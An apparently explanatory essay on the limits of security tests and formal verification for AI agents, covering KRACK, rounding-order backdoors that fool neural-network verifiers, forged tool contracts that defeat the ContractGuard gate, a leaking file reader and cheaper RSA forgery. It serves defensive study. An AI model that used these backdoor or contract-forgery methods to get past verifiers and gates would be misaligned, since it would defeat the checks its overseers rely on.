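Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* gives the best reply I know. Galois, which develops verification tools, published it in the week of the disclosure. It compares software to an adhesive sheet with air bubbles under it. People who smooth out one corner can tell the next person that it is clear, while people who poke at the sheet at random can't say much about where they have been. A proof clears an area of one class of problem for good, and reviewers can use its boundary to decide where to look next. Galois adds that formal analysis had already found a problem in an early version of WPA2, which led to a change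 in the specification.

Galois also concedes part of the criticism. It agrees that researchers are tempted to write "we have proved this protocol secure" when they have proved something narrower, and that readers who believe the broader claim stop checking what the proof didn't cover.

The history of WPA2 supports both sides. The 2017 attack didn't break the secrecy of the session key, which the 2005 proof had established. But Wi-Fi users wanted private traffic, and for twelve years the proof made the whole handshake look safer than it was. The 2020 proof came with a list of exclusions, and the next serious design flaws were in one of the excluded areas, so I think a clear statement of what a guarantee excludes is nearly as valuable as the guarantee.

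A similar argument concerns "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A developer would write a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then have to show that the AI meets the specification within that model.

Andrew Dickson objected the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that such a proof is only about the model, and that nobody can model things like human biology in enough detail to rule out the most serious threats. Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this in their proposal by saying that the model needs to describe only as much of the world as the specification and the system's use require. It can also allow for several outcomes where nobody knows which is right.

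The value of a guarantee relative to a model depends largely on how many ways the AI can affect the world. The Wi-Fi standard is written down in more than 3,000 pages, and experts modeling it still left out a repeated message. A model of everything an AI could cause by talking to people would be far harder to complete. For a controller that can only open or close a valve, such a guarantee could be well worth having, much as engineers rely on models of bridges.

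### How to test whether a list is complete

No test can prove that a list contains every attack that matters, but some can show that it doesn't.

One method is to build the list from the system's interfaces instead of from known attacks. The tester writes down everything the system reads, then asks who can change each item and what protects it. A tester who did this for a Wi-Fi frame would reach the unprotected flag by going through the header. Vanhoef found the 2021 flaws in much the same way, by systematically inspecting the standard and reading open-source Wi-Fi code. For a tool contract, the method would turn up the free-text description. It works best for finding missing channels, but it finds only those that somebody documented, so a list of header fields would not reveal a timing channel.

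The tester can also refine the grid and check whether the worst case changes. Suppose a model of the handshake delivers each of the four messages exactly once. A finer model lets each message get lost, arrive once or arrive twice, which gives 3⁴ = 81 cases. In one of them, message 3 arrives twice and message 4 gets lost, as in KRACK. If the worst case gets worse, the old grid was too coarse. If it stays the same through several refinements, that is some evidence that the grid is fine enough, but the next refinement could still change it.

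Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, did something similar for the search methods that testers use against classifiers. They split eight known methods into six components, each with two to four options, and recombined them into 576 methods, of which 568 were new. The best method depended heavily on the data, the classifier and the threat model, so a tester who uses only the well-known ones may miss successful attacks. But all 576 measure the size of a change in the same few ways, and no recombination would have produced an attack that rotates the image.

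A tester can also check the list with little effort by removing a known fix and seeing whether testing the list reveals the known attack. When Cremers and colleagues took the patches out of their model, KRACK reappeared. The 2005 model would have failed this check because it couldn't represent the attack.

Finally, the tester can ask outsiders to look for attacks without showing them the list, then check whether each attack they find is on it. If outsiders independently find 30 working attacks and all 30 are on the list, the zero-success formula gives an upper limit of 9.5% on the share of such attacks that the list misses. The limit applies only to attacks that people like these outsiders tend to find. If they all read the same papers as the tester, they will probably overlook the same attacks.

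A tester can estimate how many attacks nobody has found by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 attacks, the other finds 15, and both teams find 10 of these. The first team found two thirds of the second team's attacks, so it probably found about two thirds of all attacks, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The estimate is too low if some attacks are hard for everyone to find, and a tester should worry most about those attacks.

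### Why these tests fail for open-ended text

An AI agent that reads email has an obvious interface, the text of the email. Listing that interface barely helps the tester, because text, unlike the header of a Wi-Fi frame, has no fields with fixed meanings to check one by one.

Refining the grid doesn't work well either, because there is no natural scale to refine. Rando and colleagues explain that image researchers had one because their attacks had to stay close to the original image. Replacing a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog isn't an attack, since the right answer changes too. A jailbreak has no such limit and can use any prompt, because harmful instructions are harmful whatever prompt produced them. A tester can add languages, invented characters or longer conversations to the grid, but if the result stays stable after ten additions, that is only weak evidence that it will stay stable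 after an eleventh.

It can even be unclear which prompts belong on the list. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, where the output is harmful but the attacker gains nothing.

Outsiders are still useful for text, mainly because they keep finding attacks that fit no entry on the list. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that people still beat automated methods at finding the worst inputs, often with social engineering or multi-turn conversations. Automated attackers have improved since then, as Kurakin and colleagues' team of agents shows. Better attackers will find more of the missing entries, but nobody can say how many remain.

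Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific progress work on narrower, formally defined problems, even though some of these remain unsolved after a decade. For agents, one such problem is to list what the system can do instead of what an attacker can write. The test with an always-obeying agent does this, so it needs no list of persuasive emails, but it covers only harm done through tool calls.

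## Differences between the tested system and the deployed one

Even if a tester's list contains every attack that matters and all of them fail, the result applies only to the system the tester ran or, for a proof, to a mathematical model of it. The deployed copy may run on different hardware, pass its data through different software and gain new tools every month, so an attack that failed in the test can still succeed against it.

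### How the order of a sum changes its result

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits. The double-precision format has 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) it can store only even whole numbers. If a computer works out 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right, it rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³, subtracts, and gets 0. If it subtracts first, as in 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it gets 1. The result also depends on the format, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

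Neural networks add up long lists of numbers, and rounding can make the result depend on the order of addition. That order depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. Szász and colleagues therefore call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the result of exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every result the deployed computer might produce. They prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

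One of their examples adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number such as 2⁵³, then subtracts it. The exact answer is 512, and a verifier that adds from left to right computes bounds that contain only 512. But if the deployed computer starts with the huge number, rounding discards each 1 and the answer is 0.

Szász and colleagues used sums like this to hide a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits. A few extra neurons calculate the sum, and if the result matches a particular computing environment, they shift the network's outputs by one place so that its answer is the wrong digit. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active. The trigger doesn't depend on the image, so a tester using a machine that doesn't activate the backdoor could try every possible image and never see it.

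Processing ten images together instead of one at a time was enough to raise the accuracy of one of these networks from 0.11% to 98.11%, on the same graphics processor with the same library.

Szász and colleagues then gave the networks to eight verifiers. All eight missed the backdoor that responds to the number format and the one built on 512 ones, certifying 94 to 97 of 100 test images, about the same as for the network without a backdoor. All eight caught the easiest of the three backdoors that respond to the order of addition. MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN missed the one of middle difficulty, while DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono caught it. They attribute those four successes to luck, because nothing in the methods guarantees them. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN are part of the same software as α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition.

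This attack requires altering the network before it is verified. The backdoors also contain enormous weights, which an inspector would notice, although Szász and colleagues suggest ways to spread them over several layers. The backdoor built on 512 ones never activated in the eight environments they tried, so the failure that the verifiers missed is possible but was not observed. Networks without backdoors can have a milder form of the problem. Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which other researchers produced misclassified inputs just by changing the order of operations.

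Interval bounds become practically sound if the deployed computer always adds terms in the same order and the verifier copies that order, number format and rounding. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which Szász and colleagues suspect can't be done efficiently in general. A tester who runs every configuration on the deployed machine has an advantage because each run uses the machine's real arithmetic. The test settings still have to match those used in deployment, since a test that sends one request at a time may not cover a service that handles ten at once.

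### Why language models vary at temperature 0

At temperature 0, a language model picks the next word with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. Hosted models often give different answers, partly because of rounding. A provider processes requests from many users together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, which changes how the sums are rounded. The answer to one user's prompt can then depend on how busy the service is.

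Many models use a 16-bit number format in which 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 256, 1 and 1 in that order gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. Rounding differences in practice are usually much smaller, because the hardware keeps extra digits while it adds. They rarely matter when one word scores far higher than the others. But if "send" and "check" have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

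The digit-reading networks show that group size alone can change an output. But they were designed to magnify tiny differences, so they don't show how often an ordinary language model's output would change.

Temperature 0 therefore doesn't satisfy the premise that each configuration has a fixed outcome. The tester can treat the model as random and repeat each configuration, but 299 runs made when load is low may all add numbers in the same order. The runs need to cover the loads the service will meet in use. A gate that hides dangerous tools avoids this problem, because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the model writes.

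### Bugs next to verified code

Even if the arithmetic is right, a proved component has to exchange data with code that nobody has proved correct. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on it even when some crash or messages get lost. The researchers read the systems' code and fed them faulty network traffic and disk errors.

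They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved code to the network and disk | 11 |
| Specification, the statement of what the system should do | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Protocols, the rules by which the servers agree | 0 |

The zero in the last row is good evidence for formal verification, because Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs during more than eight months of work, and mature systems without proofs have many such bugs.

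Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi's shim treated each network read as a complete request, so a request that arrived in pieces crashed the server. In Chapar's shim, as in the attack on WPA2, the problem came from repeated messages. The shim accepted duplicates and applied them again, which could overwrite newer data with older data.

In another Verdi bug, the server used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for line breaks inside the data a client sent, so a client could hide a second command inside the first and the server would carry out both. An AI agent's platform could have the same bug. Its gate might approve a call that reads a file, and the program that runs the call might then treat whatever follows a line break in the file name as another command. A full test of the gate's decisions would miss this, because every decision would be correct.

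One crash came from code that Verdi's tools had generated from proved code. The proof did not cover memory use, and if one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, a function that called itself once per missing request ran out of memory.

The specification bugs, by contrast, let incorrect programs pass verification. IronFleet's code carried out a repeated request only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off this protection, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property. A user who expected it would still have had no guarantee of it. Two of the three bugs in the verification tools could also make the tools accept incorrect programs.

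These were research prototypes, and three systems are too few to estimate how common such bugs are elsewhere, but the location of the bugs is still useful to know. The interfaces between proved and unproved code usually came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of everything the proofs relied on, and IronFleet, which had the least unproved code, had no shim-layer bugs. The tests that Fonseca and colleagues built for these interfaces detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, makes a similar argument about newer programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. It says that a formal specification prevents a great many bugs, but that the production code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions.

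### When the trusted copy is false

ContractGuard's guarantee depends on its signed copy of the original registry. Iyer and Suresh Babu write that if an attacker replaces this copy or can forge a trusted signature, ContractGuard "degrades to no defense" and restores contracts to the values the attacker chose.

ContractGuard can even do worse than no defence if an attacker edits its trusted copy. Suppose the registry holds a correct contract for the tool that sends email, with a high risk level and a required confirmation. An attacker who can't change the registry edits the trusted copy so that the tool has a low risk level, needs no confirmation and is listed as producing summaries. Without ContractGuard, the gate would read the correct contract and hide the tool. With ContractGuard, the second check finds that the two versions differ and overwrites the correct one with the false one. The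 third check fails in the same way, because it compares what a tool returns with the effects listed in the copy.

ContractGuard cannot detect this. Iyer and Suresh Babu compare their assumption to the one behind secure websites, where a browser trusts the organizations that issue certificates. They argue that one signed file is easier to protect than a hundred contracts from different suppliers, which seems right. But a full test with a genuine copy will find no successful forgery, however badly the company guards its signing key.

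### Cheaper attacks on old RSA keys

An attacker can get past a signature check by stealing the key or by tricking someone into signing a false contract. The threat model also assumes that nobody can compute a forged signature. For most signature schemes, this means that forgery would take too much computation to be practical, but the amount required can fall.

RSA is a widely used signature scheme. Its public key, which anyone can use to check a signature, contains the product of two large primes. Someone who works out the two primes can recover the private key and sign anything. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the cost of forging signatures with old 1024-bit keys and found a cheaper way to factor such keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

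*AI留给密码学的时间不多了* (字母榜, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that cryptographers had already forged a 1024-bit signature under particular conditions, using 1,380 core-years of computing time (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Two AI agents repeated the calculation with the same algorithm in 391 core-years and finished in under four days, which requires more than 35,000 cores. The factoring result helps an attacker with many targets because, after a computationally heavy first stage, each extra 1024-bit number takes about a thirtieth of the computation needed by earlier methods of the same kind.

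An attacker can now realistically rent 35,000 cores for four days, so a registry that still used 1024-bit keys could not safely assume that forgery is impossible. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA number, the second factoring record in 16 days. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2048-bit keys are still out of reach of non-quantum computers.

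Attacks can weaken newer schemes too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production system. According to 字母榜, HAWK had been through two rounds of expert review, and one researcher working with Claude found the weakness in about 60 hours.

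On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name the algorithms. It says the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which both companies plan to adopt for their own systems by mid-2027. It also notes that the weaknesses "have always existed", so a 2024 security test that relied on one of the affected algorithms had a false premise, although nobody knew it.

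Some reported weaknesses make no practical difference. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) covers a separate attack on post-quantum standards that would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Testers should record the signature scheme and key length they assumed with each result, so that people who rely on the test can tell which reported weaknesses matter.

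### Emails that the test doesn't count

The test of ContractGuard counts an attack as successful if the agent calls the dangerous tool. Suppose a supplier's file reader has an honest-looking contract, but its code also emails every file it opens to the supplier. The agent calls the file reader, as the user wanted, and never calls the tool that sends email. The test does not count this attack as successful, even though the supplier has received the file.

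This attack can't occur in the benchmark because a simulated tool can affect only the list of facts that the gate reads. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that their run-time check protects only this list. Protecting it stops one bad action from leading to further unauthorized calls.

Possible controls that act before the harm is done include a trial run, an isolated environment with limited permissions, and a person's approval for anything irreversible. Each needs its own test. A malicious tool might behave well in a trial run and badly afterwards, much as the digit-reading networks did on different machines. An isolated environment without network access would stop the file reader from sending anything, whether or not it detected the test. A delay also helps. If the mail server holds outgoing messages for five minutes, a check that runs after the tool can still cancel them.

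The tester should also measure an attack's success where the harm would occur, by counting the emails that reach the mail server, for example, or comparing the bank balance before and after the test. A tester who reads only the agent's list of facts would miss the leaked file, even if the test included the malicious tool.

### Running the list again after a change

Companies often change their agents by adding tools, switching models or widening permissions. A test result applies only to the version tested, but a small exhaustive test is easy to repeat. If each configuration took one second, the 1,794 in the search on ContractGuard would take about half an hour, so a company could run them before every release.

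A company that adds a tool has to rerun the whole list of attacks, because the new tool can change the results for existing tools. Suppose the new tool confirms recipients automatically from the user's address book. Its contract is accurate, but the gate can now obtain the "recipient confirmed" authorization in another way, and may show the sending tool in tasks where it used to be hidden. Testing only forgeries of the new tool's contract would miss this. The new tool may also allow attacks that aren't on the list, so someone has to review the list before rerunning it.

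Attack success rates measured on one language model don't carry over if the company switches to another. The result with an obedient agent still holds after the switch, unless the new model has a feature that bypasses the gate, such as built-in web search.

Some changes happen without the company's knowledge. A provider may update a model without changing its name, and a supplier may change a tool's code without changing its contract. The company can store a digital fingerprint of its own gate, contracts and settings with each test result, and block the system from starting if the current versions don't match it. A fingerprint can't detect changes to a tool that runs on someone else's server, because the company can't see the code.

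### Adding up the remaining risks

A simple bound combines these risks. If an exhaustive test found no successful attack, a breach can happen only if the attack was off the list, the running system differs from the tested one, or a trust assumption has failed. If none of these is true, the attack is one that the tester has already seen fail on the same system. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so over any period:

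chance of a breach ≤ chance of a breach by an attack off the list + chance that the running system differs + chance that a trust assumption fails

The second term counts only differences that could let an attack succeed. The leaking file reader is one, since no tool in the benchmark could send anything on its own. The bound also assumes that the tester judged every run correctly. If the tester could have missed successful attacks, the bound needs a fourth term to account for them.

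Here is an example for one year of use, with invented numbers:

| Source of risk | Before the test | After a full test with no success |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on the list works | 30% | 0% |
| A breach by an attack off the list | 4% | 4% |
| The running system differs | 2% | 2% |
| A trust assumption fails | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Upper limit on the chance of a breach | 36.5% | 6.5% |

The test removed the largest risk but didn't change the other three. Running the same list again, or with more wordings of each injected instruction, would leave the limit at 6.5%. Rerunning the list before each release could lower the 2%, and better protection for the signing key could lower the 0.5%, but even a perfectly safe key would only lower the limit to 6%. In this example, the company would gain most by looking for attacks that aren't on the list.

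The bound holds whether or not the three risks are independent. If they were, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995, or 6.4%, slightly less than their sum of 6.5%. The chance of a breach could be much lower, since a system can differ from the tested one for a year without anyone exploiting the difference.

These terms are hard to estimate in practice. Interface tests and release records give some evidence about the second term. The third term depends on how well people guard a key and on mathematical knowledge, which may change without warning. The first term can rise after the test, because an attacker who reads the published list knows which attacks to skip. If attackers can write any text they like and the system relies on the model to resist it, an estimate of the first term might be 60%. The upper limit would then be above 60% even if every attack on the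 list scored zero.
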